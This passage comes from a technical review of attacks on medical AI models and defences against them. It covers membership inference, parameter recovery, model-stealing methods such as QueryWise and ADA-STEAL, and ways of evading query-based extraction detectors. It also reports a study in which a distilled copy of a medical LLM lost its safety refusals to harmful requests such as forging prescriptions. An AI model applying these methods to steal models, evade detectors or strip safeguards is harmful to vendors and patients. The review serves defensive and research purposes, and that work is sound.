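They then tried to work out from the coefficients which patients' data the model was trained on. They used six public cohorts (groups of patients from particular studies) of 35 to 964 people. For each possible combination of cohorts, they trained 100 regressions with every choice of training settings. They then trained a small neural network to estimate, from a regression's coefficients, the probability that each cohort was in the training data.

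Given LORIS's published coefficients, this network assigned a probability of 1.0000 to the cohort used to train LORIS and at most 0.0007 to any other. With the coefficients reconstructed through the form, it assigned 0.9944 to the training cohort, but also 0.8138 to a cohort that LORIS's developers had held back for testing. Both cohorts came from the same original dataset, so the reconstructed coefficients were accurate enough to identify the dataset but not to reliably separate its training and test parts.

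LORIS's coefficients, code and data were already public, so the attack exposed no secret and the researchers could check their results. The attack showed that keeping the coefficients off the website would not have stopped its users from recovering them.

### What hiding the parameters bought

The researchers repeated the second step on thousands of models, giving the attacker either the predicted classes of 100 patients, the predicted probabilities for those patients, or the model's parameters. Each score below is the share of cohorts that the attack correctly marked as in or out of the training data. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and 0.82 means about five in six cohorts were marked correctly.

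| Model | Labels only | Probabilities | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression from a single training run | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Regression averaged over many runs | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Neural network with two small hidden layers | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

For the single-run regression, hiding the parameters but showing probabilities lowered the score by only 0.02. This is unsurprising because exact probabilities reveal the parameters. Hiding the probabilities as well lowered the score by about another 0.09, but it was still far above chance.

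The averaged regression leaked more at every level. To build it, developers split the data into three parts, train on two, repeat this with different splits and average the coefficients of all the resulting models. LORIS was built similarly, with more repetitions. Averaging reduces the chance effects of any one split, so the remaining pattern identifies the training data more clearly. It did not make the model noticeably more accurate, so Pareja Monturiol and colleagues advise developers to use cross-validation to choose a model but not to deploy the average.

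The neural network's parameters are not safe to publish, even though attacking them directly worked less well than attacking the network's answers. Anyone with the parameters can run the network and attack its answers, and so also reach 0.86. Hiding the parameters therefore gave no measurable protection against this attack as long as users still saw probabilities. The direct attack probably scored lower because it was bad at finding patterns in 818 parameters at once.

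In a harder test, the researchers added the smallest cohort, 35 patients, to the largest, 964 patients, and checked whether the attack could detect the addition. Against an averaged regression, the attack was right every time using the parameters, 92% of the time using probabilities, and 51% of the time using labels, which is no better than guessing. Against a single-run regression, the figures were 71%, 62% and 60%. A developer would therefore protect a small group better by avoiding averaging or withholding probabilities than by hiding only the parameters.

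All these figures come from conditions that favour the attacker, who knows how the developers trained the model and has the records of every candidate cohort. The attack can only pick from a list of known public cohorts. If it succeeds, it shows that a particular study or hospital supplied data, but it does not identify individual patients. That can still be sensitive when the group is small and its members share a rare cancer.

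### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one patient, A the training procedure, and S any set of models that training might produce. Training satisfies differential privacy with the parameter ε (epsilon) if, whichever way round one takes D and D′,

ln( P[A(D) ∈ S] / P[A(D′) ∈ S] ) ≤ ε

Including one patient can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose an attacker starts out 50% sure that a patient was in the training data. After seeing the model, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, and 73% if it is 1. At ε = 10 the limit is 99.995%, so the guarantee offers practically no protection, though the noise may still stop real attacks.

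The definition concerns one patient. For a group, the limit grows with each member, so a model with ε = 0.1 for one patient has ε = 3.5 for a cohort of 35, and an attacker could in theory be 97% sure that the whole cohort was in the training data. The limit grows in the same way when one patient contributes several scans. 정 reports a warning from medical AI researchers in Munich that the protection has to be set per patient, not per record.

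Developers can make a regression differentially private by adding random noise to the quantity that training minimizes or to the finished coefficients. In a neural network, they usually cap how much each record can influence a training step and add noise to the step. Encryption is no substitute because, as *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* points out, a model trained on encrypted data still reveals what it learned through its predictions, and only differential privacy formally limits that.

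### Scrambling the parameters

The other defence that Pareja Monturiol and colleagues tested replaces the finished model with a tensor train, a chain of small matrices, one for each feature and one for the output. The patient's value for a feature determines the numbers in that feature's matrix, and multiplying the matrices gives the answer. For a regression with 21 coefficients, the chain has 22 matrices and 168 parameters.

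To build it, the researchers ran the original model on 50 patients and coarsened its answers into b levels. With b = 2, every probability below 0.5 became one low value and every probability above it became one high value. They then fitted the chain to these coarse answers. In their tests, the 50 patients came from the training set, although they describe the method as needing no patient data.

The last step scrambles the parameters. Between two neighbouring matrices G₁ and G₂, one can insert any invertible matrix M followed by its inverse:

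G₁G₂ = (G₁M)(M⁻¹G₂)

The parameters in both links change, but their product stays the same. With single numbers, 2 × 6 and 4 × 3 both equal 12, and someone who sees only the second pair can't tell that the developer started with the first. The researchers chose M at random for the links, so someone who reads the stored parameters learns nothing beyond the answers that the chain gives.

Those answers still leak information about the patients, because the chain imitates a model trained on those patients' data. Although the researchers fitted the chain to coarse answers, it returns a smooth range of probabilities. An attacker can use these probabilities to estimate the original regression's coefficients and then attack the estimates, as the figures in brackets show. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random responder above a random non-responder. The AUC column is for models trained on the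 largest cohort and tested on the 515 held-out patients.

| Model | Labels only | Probabilities | Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, unprotected | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| With noise, ε = 1 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| With noise, ε = 10 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Tensor train, b = 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.51 (0.75) | 0.69 |
| Tensor train, b = 10 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.51 (0.81) | 0.72 |
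| Neural network, unprotected | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| With noise, ε ≈ 1 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| With noise, ε ≈ 10 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Same training method, no noise | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Tensor train, b = 2 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

For the regression, if users see probabilities, noise at ε = 10 looks better than the tensor train because it has a lower attack score and a higher AUC. If they see only labels, the tensor train with b = 2 leaks less but is less accurate. Noise strong enough to give a meaningful privacy guarantee ruined the regression.

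The tensor train does better than added noise for the neural network, but the comparison is uneven because the noisy networks trained for half as many rounds and with a cap on each record's influence. These two changes alone cut the attack score from 0.86 to 0.74.

A clinician might also prefer the tensor train because its scores still rose steadily with the true response rate. The noisy regression's scores did not at ε = 10, which makes them harder to use for ranking patients. But some conversions failed and produced models that performed close to chance, so a developer has to validate the converted model as if it were new.

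### Finding individual patients

An attack's success across a cohort is a poor measure of the risk to any one patient. *SoK* (2024), a study of security and privacy risks in healthcare AI, suggested that membership inference might not pose a severe risk to models that read electrocardiograms. Moritz Knolle of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and his colleagues challenged such reassurance in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, published in *Nature* in June 2026. According to TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), earlier work had averaged the risk over all patients, whereas this team measured it for each one.

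An attack's average success rate can hide how well it works on some patients. If an attack is always right about one patient in 1,000 and guesses for the rest, its average is 50.05%.

Knolle's team used seven clinical datasets, including chest X-rays, skin and eye images, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency records. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* gives the size of two of them, 21,799 electrocardiograms and 377,110 chest X-rays. According to 정, the team trained 200 models on each dataset, each using a random half of the patients, so any given patient's data was used to train about 100 of them. A model's predictions are usually more confident for records it was trained on.

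Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used the same design and give a formula for a record's exposure:

θ = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²) )

Here μ_in and σ_in are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence score among models trained on the record, μ_out and σ_out are the same quantities among models not trained on it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.3. If μ_in is 2.0 and μ_out is 1.9, θ is 0.59, not much better than guessing. If an unusual scan has a μ_in of 2.0 and a μ_out of 0.9, θ is 0.995, and the attacker is almost always right.

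In Knolle's study, the attack performed close to chance on average in each dataset, but it identified some patients almost without error. Larger models were more vulnerable. 정 reports that in the skin dataset, the share of patients the attack identified correctly rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 as the models grew.

The most exposed patients tended to belong to groups with few members in the data. Nature Asia's *Health sciences* (2026) lists people with rare diseases, racial minorities, people from less common socioeconomic groups and those of the less common gender in a dataset. Among the riskiest 1% of emergency records, Black patients were over-represented by 31%, patients on Medicaid (US public insurance for people on low incomes) by 126%, and cancer patients by 18%. The Medicaid figure means that only about 2.3% of those patients' records fell into the riskiest 1%, so group membership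 is a poor guide to who needs protection.

Knolle told laSexta's *La IA médica puede exponer la privacidad de pacientes con enfermedades raras* that his team saw no clear pattern among the riskiest cases until they looked at subgroups. Askari and Golnari found that how unusual an image was partly explained its exposure, while how strongly it revealed the patient's sex, age or race explained almost none of it. Removing that demographic information did not change the leak.

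According to TUM, the attacker needs access to the model, the patient's record and computers to train comparison models. Someone who already has the record may learn little more from finding out that it was in the training data, unless that reveals a diagnosis the record doesn't show. In an article by Ntumba for Imperial College London, the computer scientist Ben Glocker gives the example of an immunotherapy model that uses routine blood tests. Knowing that a patient's test was in the training data could reveal that the patient has cancer. The researchers who ran the audit also had many models trained on the same data, which an outsider would rarely have, so the audit probably overstates what most attackers could do.

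Developers can reduce the risk by choosing a simpler model. Askari and Golnari kept existing image networks unchanged and trained only a final part on chest X-rays. With one of these networks, a simple linear final part gave the attack an overall AUC of 0.694, against 0.907 for a larger one that diagnosed no better. With the linear part, 1.4% of patients had a θ of at least 0.9 for their most exposed image, against 59.6% with the larger one. The network's makers had already trained it on this dataset, so Askari and Golnari treat these results as an upper bound. On a second dataset, the shares were 1.5% and 16.8%.

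Knolle's team recommends differential privacy and strict access control. Georg Kaissis, a senior author, told TUM that the added noise does not affect the model's calculations, which is hard to reconcile with the LORIS tests. Dataset size probably explains much of the difference, since noise that hides one patient among hundreds of thousands distorts the overall pattern far less than noise that hides one among 964.

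### Exact recovery from neural networks

Recovering a neural network's parameters takes more than a few subtractions, but researchers can recover some of them exactly. Kurian and Aysu (2025) explain in *Train to Defend* how this works for networks built from ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's answer therefore changes along straight lines, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off.

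Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and 6 for its two inputs, and the network multiplies its output by 3. When the neuron switches on, the slope of the answer changes by 3 × 2 = 6 along the first input and 3 × 6 = 18 along the second. Other neurons contribute the same slope on both sides of the bend, so they don't affect this change. From the two changes, the attacker learns that the weights are in the ratio 1 to 3. The attacker then runs further tests to find which side of the bend the neuron is active on, and moves on to the next layer.

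In 2020 this attack worked only on networks of up to three layers, because finding the neurons' active sides required an exhaustive search. By 2024 researchers had a faster method for that step and had demonstrated it on networks with up to eight layers. Others had developed versions of the attack that need only labels. In the tests that Kurian and Aysu report, the smallest network took about 655,000 queries and 14 minutes, and one with two hidden layers of 128 neurons took about 12 million queries and four hours.

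As of 2025, the attacks had worked only on fully connected networks with ReLU or similar neurons, and not on large language models or the convolutional networks common in medical imaging. The attacker must also know the architecture and be able to submit any input. A small network behind a public risk calculator could meet these conditions. Limiting queries would help protect such a network, but not a regression. An attacker can copy a larger model's behaviour without recovering its parameters exactly.

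Kurian and Aysu describe their method as the first defence against exact recovery. During training, it penalises differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer. Similar neurons switch on at nearly the same inputs, so they are hard for the attack to tell apart. The defended networks withstood the attack for 48 hours, their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and they ran as fast as before.

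The protection may work only against attackers who use the existing software. That software keeps searching until it has found as many distinct neurons as the layer contains, and it fails when some look alike. But one neuron can replace two identical ones if it has their combined output, so an attacker who accepted fewer neurons might still build a network that gives the same answers. Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that their method does not improve theoretical security. They tested it on random data and handwritten digits. To use it, a vendor would have to retrain its clinical model.

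## Copying imaging and report-writing models through their interface

### How copying works

Published attacks can't yet recover the parameters of a large image network exactly, but a competitor can copy its behaviour without them. In functional copying, the competitor trains a second model to give much the same answers as the hidden model, which researchers call the victim. The second model can have any network design and is trained on images labelled with the victim's answers, as if specialists had supplied the labels.

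Copying a model through its interface is worthwhile because the model's outputs can serve as training labels. Hospitals and public archives hold plenty of unlabelled scans, but a developer normally has to pay specialists to state what each one shows. Someone copying a model can get each label by querying it instead.

Accuracy measures how often a copy gives the right diagnosis. Agreement, which Zhao and colleagues call fidelity, measures how often it gives the same answer as the victim model, right or wrong. If the victim is right on 90 of 100 scans and the copy agrees with it on 80, the copy could be right on between 70 and 90, depending on which answers differ. A competitor who wants to sell a product needs accuracy, while someone who wants to use the copy to prepare manipulated scans needs agreement, because the copy has to fail where the victim fails.

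### A gallbladder cancer classifier

Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, copied RadFormer, a network that classifies ultrasound images of the gallbladder as normal, benign or malignant. Its developers trained it on 1,255 images from 218 patients and published it, but the researchers treated it as hidden and used only its predicted class. They limited themselves to 5,000 queries, whereas attacks on models for everyday photographs often need far more, sometimes millions. They drew the queries from 64 public ultrasound videos containing 15,800 frames.

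Their method, QueryWise, also uses the frames that the copier never sends. A first network learns from the victim's labels and estimates class probabilities for the remaining frames. A second network, the final copy, learns from both the labels and the estimates, ignoring frames on which the first network is less than 95% confident. A slowly updated average of the second network supplies further estimates, so that the copy doesn't simply repeat the first network's mistakes.

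In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader or model identified, and specificity is the share of images without cancer that it did not flag. The radiologists' results come from an earlier study.

| | Accuracy | Agreement with victim | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 90.2% | – | 92.9% | 90.0% |
| Most accurate copy (QueryWise) | 77.1% | 77.1% | 90% | 76% |
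| Same network, labelled frames only | 71.3% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 81.3% |
| Copy with the highest agreement (QueryWise) | 73.0% | 80.3% | 81% | 79% |
| Least accurate copy | 62.3% | 67.2% | 66.7% | 81.3% |
| Radiologist A | 70.0% | – | 70.7% | 87.3% |
| Radiologist B | 68.3% | – | 73.2% | 81.1% |

The paper doesn't give the size of the test set, but the models' accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of images if it had 122. The cancer figures fit 42 malignant images and 80 others. If so, the victim model classified about 110 images correctly and the best copy about 94. Accuracy must count all three classes, because radiologist A's accuracy is lower than both the sensitivity and the specificity, which is impossible with only two classes.

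The copy is 13 points less accurate than the original. It missed about 4 of the 42 cancers, compared with 3 for the original, and raised about 19 false alarms, compared with 8. A clinic using the copy would find nearly as many cancers but send more than twice as many patients without cancer for further tests.

The evidence that the copy outperformed the radiologists is weak, although Raj and colleagues stress this result. The copy scored 77% on 122 images, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 84%, which includes radiologist A's 70%. It was also the best of eleven copies that the researchers scored on the same images, so some of its lead is probably luck.

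The test may also have made copying easier than it would usually be. Overlapping research teams published the victim's training images and the videos, so the videos may resemble the training images more than a stranger's images would. Copying worked less well on the second victim, which distinguishes COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy lungs on ultrasound. That model was right 89.9% of the time, and its copies were right 64% to 66% of the time. The copies recognised 33% to 57% of the COVID-19 images, against 83% for the victim. QueryWise gave the highest agreement here but the lowest accuracy.

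These results justify concern about a competitor who wants to start developing a product cheaply, but they don't show that 5,000 labels are enough to build an equal product.

### A model that writes X-ray reports

Someone copying a model may not need medical images. Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, copied CheXagent, an open model with about 8 billion parameters that writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. They sent it images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of everyday things.

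CheXagent wrote a report for each photograph, but the reports were repetitive and rarely mentioned disease, so a copy trained on them learned little about illness. The researchers' method, ADA-STEAL, makes the reports more varied. An ordinary language model writes descriptions of normal and abnormal chests. The copier then uses the unfinished copy to alter each photograph so that CheXagent is more likely to respond with such a description, and sends CheXagent the altered photograph. CheXagent reported an enlarged heart and low lung volumes in an altered photograph of a mushroom. The attack started with 500 photographs and used 1,500 queries in total.

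The researchers tested the copies on 3,858 real X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection and 590 from IU X-Ray. They scored the generated reports with RadGraph, which extracts the findings in each report and the relations between them, and compares these with a radiologist's report.

| Copier's starting model | Test set | Before copying | Plain copying | ADA-STEAL | Victim | ADA-STEAL as a share of the victim's score |
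|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS, a general model | MIMIC-CXR | 0.7 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 20.7 | 75% |
| IDEFICS, a general model | IU X-Ray | 0.3 | 14.0 | 19.4 | 26.1 | 74% |
| CheXagent with a general language part | MIMIC-CXR | 0.6 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 20.7 | 90% |
| CheXagent with a general language part | IU X-Ray | 0.5 | 22.0 | 25.8 | 26.1 | 99% |

For the two highest shares, the researchers started the copy from the victim itself, CheXagent, and replaced its clinically trained language part with the general one it was built from. An attacker who doesn't know what the victim was built from would get results closer to the IDEFICS rows. A vendor that builds on a public model is more exposed, because a copier who guesses the base can start from a close relative. Guessing the base can be easy. Zhou and colleagues cite a tool that told 42 versions of language models apart with over 95% accuracy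 after eight exchanges.

The victim itself scored only 26.1, so a copy that reaches 99% of that score still matches radiologists' reports poorly. Med-Flamingo, a weaker victim, scored 2.7 and its copy 1.2. The researchers compared the copies with radiologists' reports, so the scores in the table measure the quality of the copies' output but not how closely it agrees with the victim's.

Shen and colleagues tested no defences, but an operator could stop this version of the attack by rejecting anything that isn't a chest X-ray, with almost no disruption to clinical use. The check would not stop someone who has real X-rays, because they could copy the model without using altered pictures.

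### Medical language models

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical language model. They trained an open general model, LLaMA-3 8B, on 25,000 of the answers for about $12.

They describe the copy as highly faithful, but their measurements don't support this. On BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, the copy scored 0.416 against Meditron. LLaMA-3, the model used to make the copy, scored 0.495 before it was trained on Meditron's answers, so the training made it less similar by this measure. Another measure of similarity rose slightly, from 0.320 to 0.348. A later table lists the copy's BERTScore as 0.541, with no explanation for the difference. The $12 model may therefore be far from a working copy of Meditron.

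The safety result is clearer. The researchers gave each model 50 harmful medical requests, such as how to forge a prescription, and had an automated classifier judge the replies. It marked 43 of the copy's replies as unsafe, against 33 of Meditron's and 23 of the original LLaMA-3's. On 5,000 machine-written requests, the unsafe shares were 65%, 49% and 48%, respectively. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on harmless data alone weakened a model's refusals, so copying may not be the cause. Either way, a patient who uses the copy lacks whatever protection the original vendor built in.

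Broader research also suggests that copied language models are less capable than they sound. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to imitate a larger one mostly picked up its style and rarely its knowledge or ability. A medical chatbot trained this way could sound like the original but be wrong more often.

In later work, *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to choose better questions. They start with general prompts and pick out the medical terms in the answers. For each term, they ask what it is, what types it has, what it does and what it belongs to. They always ask next the question on which the copy is least certain. If the copy's answer differs too much from the victim's, they ask the victim to explain the mistake. In both medicine and finance, they report better results with fewer queries than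 earlier methods. So a vendor can't assume that a copier needs a large set of medical questions to begin.

### Accounts, contracts and shorter answers

The simplest defence for an operator is to identify the customer behind every query. The operator can then set limits per customer, investigate odd behaviour and close accounts. Without identity checks, a copier who reaches a limit can open another account. The contract can also forbid customers to train models on the answers and allow the operator to ask for an explanation of unusual use.

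Requiring staff to log in disrupts clinical work very little if they can use their normal hospital login. A separate password for each tool would slow down an emergency department and encourage people to share accounts, which would defeat the purpose of individual logins. A contract that forbids copying the model deters a hospital with a reputation to protect, but does little against a company that buys access through a partner clinic. The vendor can also enforce it only after discovering the copy. The contract should permit independent evaluation so that honest researchers don't breach it.

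The next step is to return less detail. A copier learns far more from an answer of 55% benign, 40% malignant and 5% normal than from the word "benign", because the percentages show that the image is close to the boundary between two classes. Removing such numbers has stopped some attacks that recover parameters. Zhou and colleagues describe how researchers reconstructed one layer of OpenAI's production models for less than $20 from the probabilities the interface returned with each word. Providers then restricted those features.

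Functional copying is harder to stop by withholding probabilities. All of the gallbladder copies in the table above learned from class names alone, and QueryWise replaces the missing probabilities with its own estimates. Whether doctors need the probabilities depends on the task. A label may be enough for a narrow screening tool that only decides whether a patient needs a specialist, but a radiologist deciding which scan to read first needs the probability.

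### Explanations as extra training data

Doctors often want to know why a model gave an answer, but the explanation gives someone copying the model more to learn from. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies of the conflict between explanation and privacy. It cites several in which researchers used explanations to build surrogate models, and notes that attacks have worked against types of explanation now in commercial use.

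If the interface returns a heat map, the copier can train a network to reproduce both the victim's label and the map, so that the network learns to rely on the same parts of the image. A heat map contains far more data than a label. A label with three possible values carries at most 1.6 bits, so 5,000 labels carry at most about 1 kilobyte. A coarse heat map of 14 by 14 squares in 256 shades takes up 196 bytes, so six maps hold more data than all 5,000 labels. Much of that data is redundant, since neighbouring squares tend to have similar shades, but even a fraction of it would add a lot to the label alone.

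For models that use laboratory values, a list of scores for each factor saves the copier a separate query for each value.

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would change the model's answer, for example that a warning would disappear if the patient's albumin were 3.6 instead of 3.1. This gives someone copying the model a point on the boundary between two answers. If they saw only labels, they would need about seven queries to find such a point among 100 possible values, halving the range each time.

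Explanations can warn a doctor that the model is relying on the wrong thing, so removing them all would be a serious loss. An operator can instead show the map only when a doctor asks for it, as a coarse overlay in the hospital's image viewer, without returning it as data through the programming interface. For laboratory values, the screen can name the three most important factors without their scores. These measures make copying harder, but a persistent attacker could still save the screens, so some information would still leak.

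### Limits on the number of queries

A rate limit caps how many studies a customer can send per hour or day. It stops someone trying to copy the model from sending a whole archive over a weekend, and it costs the operator almost nothing.

A daily query limit can't stop a customer whose normal use already produces enough answers to copy the model. A clinic that sends 200 studies a day reaches ADA-STEAL's 1,500 queries in eight days and the gallbladder test's 5,000 in 25. To stretch 5,000 queries over a year, the vendor would have to allow only about 14 a day, and the clinic couldn't use the model for the other 186 studies.

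Through ordinary use, such a clinic could save the model's answers to its own patients' scans and train a network on them later. Those scans are better training material than frames from public videos because they are the kind of image the model was made for. Several clinics could pool their saved answers and finish sooner.

QueryWise makes query limits even less effective because it also learns from images it never sends to the victim model. A limit caps how many labels a copier can obtain, but not how many images it can train on.

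In practice, a limit therefore helps keep each customer near the volume in its contract. A clinic that normally sends 200 studies a day might trigger a warning at 400 and be blocked only at a much higher number. The limit has to allow for surges after a bus crash or during flu season, and for a hospital that re-reads old scans after an update. If the model helps with urgent cases, a warning to the vendor's staff is safer than an automatic refusal.

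### Detecting suspicious traffic

Instead of counting queries, the operator can look for a change in what customers send. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, developed such a test for language models. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares a window of 1,500 new queries with samples of earlier, ordinary ones. The score, called the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

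average similarity among the new queries + average similarity among the old queries − 2 × average similarity between new and old

Suppose ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.50 to each other. If the new queries are also ordinary, the score is 0.50 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0. If a copier's queries have an average similarity of 0.60 to each other and 0.45 to the old queries, the score is 0.60 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.20. The operator sets the alarm threshold by comparing samples of ordinary queries with one another, so the test requires no examples of attacks.

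Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen pairs of attack queries and normal queries, including medical questions. It raised a false alarm in 0.3% of windows of normal traffic. The table shows how often it detected an attack when the copier's queries made up part of the traffic.

| Copier's share of the 1,500 queries | Windows detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

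The false-alarm rate is low enough for daily use. A vendor with 500 hospitals, each filling one window a week, would see one or two false alarms a week and could call the hospital about each. But the clinic with 200 studies a day would need more than a week to fill a window, and shorter windows worked badly. In a smaller comparison, windows of 100 queries detected only 1.2% of attacks at the 5% level, against 74.4% for windows of 1,500.

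A copier who stays at 5% has 75 queries in each window and needs 67 windows to reach 5,000. Copiers whose queries closely resemble normal ones may escape detection in every window, while clumsy ones trigger an alarm in the first. The 59% is an average over fourteen very different cases, so it can't be treated as an independent chance of detection in each window, which would make detection almost certain.

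Copiers can also adapt to avoid detection. Liu and colleagues chose attack queries that looked more ordinary, and when these made up 5% of traffic, detection fell from 84% to 70% in one language task. The copy's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. When attack queries made up 10% or more of traffic, the test still detected the attack in every window.

The samples of ordinary traffic must be free of attack queries. When 5% of them were attack queries, the test raised false alarms in 62.7% of ordinary windows and detected almost none of the windows with 5% attack traffic. An operator who sets up the test after a copier has been active for months could unknowingly include attack queries in the samples. Normal traffic also changes over time, so the operator needs to refresh the samples from customers it trusts.

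All of this concerns text. PRADA, an older detector developed for image queries, failed when the researchers applied it unmodified to text. It flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers. A detector that works on text may likewise fail on scans, so a vendor of imaging software would have to test it on its own traffic.

Comparing queries with normal chest X-rays should easily detect ADA-STEAL's altered photographs. It will not detect a hospital that saves the model's answers to scans of its own patients, because those queries are ordinary. A hospital's traffic can also change for good reasons, such as a new scanner, a new specialist clinic or an outbreak. An alarm is a reason to ask the customer about the queries, because cutting off the service at once could harm patients.

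### Deliberately altered answers

Some defences change the model's answers so that a network trained to copy them learns the wrong behaviour. Maximum Angular Deviation alters the probabilities the model returns so that each training step moves the copy in a direction as far as possible from the one the unaltered answers would produce. Gradient Redirection moves the copy in a direction the defender chooses. Adaptive Misinformation gives misleading answers mainly to inputs unlike those the model usually receives.

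Raj and colleagues tested all three on a simplified version of the gallbladder model, against three ways of choosing the copier's queries. The figures are accuracies.

| | No defence | Maximum Angular Deviation | Adaptive Misinformation | Gradient Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 89.3% | 80.3% | 88.5% | 86.9% |
| Copy, random queries | 75.4% | 78.7% | 62.3% | 69.7% |
| Copy, queries on uncertain images | 74.6% | 64.8% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
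| Copy, queries chosen for variety | 70.5% | 72.1% | 73.0% | 79.5% |

The defences made the copy worse in four of the nine combinations and better in five. No defence worked against all three copiers, and the copier who chose varied images did better under every defence. The test set is small, so some of these differences are due to chance, but a vendor can't rely on a defence that sometimes improves the copy.

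Each defense made the victim model less accurate. If the test set had 122 images, Maximum Angular Deviation caused 11 additional wrong answers and Gradient Redirection caused 3. Adaptive Misinformation caused only 1, and it lowered the accuracy of two of the copies by 9 and 13 points. But it deliberately gives misleading answers to unusual inputs because they resemble an attack, and these inputs may include scans from an old machine or of patients with rare anatomy.

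Altering a model's answers to hinder copying conflicts more sharply with accurate diagnosis when the model hides its probabilities and returns only labels. The alteration then affects a copier only if it changes the label, which also changes the diagnosis the doctor sees. In written reports, no part of the text can be altered harmlessly. Shen and colleagues point out that medical reports have to stay truthful and that existing defences of this kind don't suit them.

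A gentler approach leads the copier towards useless questions. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) set out a trail of linked topics that a copier's software is likely to follow but that add little to the copy's skill. In medical and financial tests on language models, this lowered the copies' agreement with the original model by 6.2% on average, with no loss of accuracy for legitimate users. A clinic that asks about its own patients would never enter the trail. The protection is small, and it works only against copiers who explore a subject by following up earlier answers.

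### Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks and fingerprints don't prevent copying, but they can help an owner prove it. An owner can identify a stolen parameter file by checking whether the model gives a particular odd answer to a secret input. This check is of little use against someone who trains a copy on the model's answers, because that person never receives the file and is unlikely to send the secret input. The mark has to be in the model's ordinary answers, so that a network trained on them learns it too.

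*Cryptographic Fingerprinting for Medical AI*, a proof of concept from 2025, puts a mark in the model's uncertainty values without changing the predicted class. Its test used 1,200 synthetic heart signals representing four conditions. The model kept its 99.33% accuracy but needed 12.92% more computation. An attacker with 1,500 queries built a copy that was 98.33% accurate and agreed with the original on 99% of signals, which the paper presents as statistical evidence of theft.

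That agreement proves very little. A model that is wrong on 0.67% of signals and another that is wrong on 1.67% can disagree on at most 2.34%, so they must agree on at least 97.66% even if they were developed independently. Treating agreement as proof of copying would therefore implicate any honest competitor with a good model. Shared mistakes are better evidence, because independent models are less likely to make the same ones. But the gallbladder model made only about 12 mistakes on its test images, and a court would probably want more. Near-perfect accuracy on synthetic signals also gives a hospital little evidence of how a model will perform on real recordings, which can be affected by noise and loose electrodes.

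Marking the uncertainty values has two further drawbacks. The mark works only if the operator returns those values, so an owner has to choose between marking them and leaving them out of the answers. Marking also changes the number doctors use to judge how far to trust a result, so the owner would have to check that the stated risks still match how often patients fall ill.

Copiers can also attack the watermark. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which querying a watermarked language model revealed enough about some types of watermark to remove them or forge them on other text. Forgery could let a dishonest rival make an innocent company's product look like a copy. Even a watermark that resists these attacks helps only if the owner can query the suspected product, which is easy for a public chatbot and hard for software that a competitor sells only to hospitals. A vendor that expects to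 need evidence of copying should record the watermarked model's answers to a fixed set of test images before release and have an outside party hold the dated record.

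## Manipulated inputs when the parameters are hidden

Some people copy a model to fool the original. *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (Koga and Takemoto, 2021) provides the most direct comparison of attacks on medical images with and without the parameters. Attacks that used the parameters typically changed the model's answer on 60% to 90% of images, and attacks that used only the model's answers did so on 40% to 80%. Hiding the parameters therefore helps only modestly against altered images. It helps much less with models that read text, because an attacker can write them an instruction.

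### What an attacker gains from the parameters

An attacker who wants to mislead a model without visibly changing an image has to know which way to change each pixel. For example, an invented model might multiply the brightness of each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 X-ray by a weight of either +0.005 or −0.005, then add up the results to get the log-odds of disease. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. Someone who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. That is about 2.5 of the 255 steps of grey in an ordinary image file. Each change lowers the sum by only 0.00005, but together they lower it by about 2.5. If the log-odds were 1.25, they fall to about −1.25, and the predicted risk drops from 78% to 22%.

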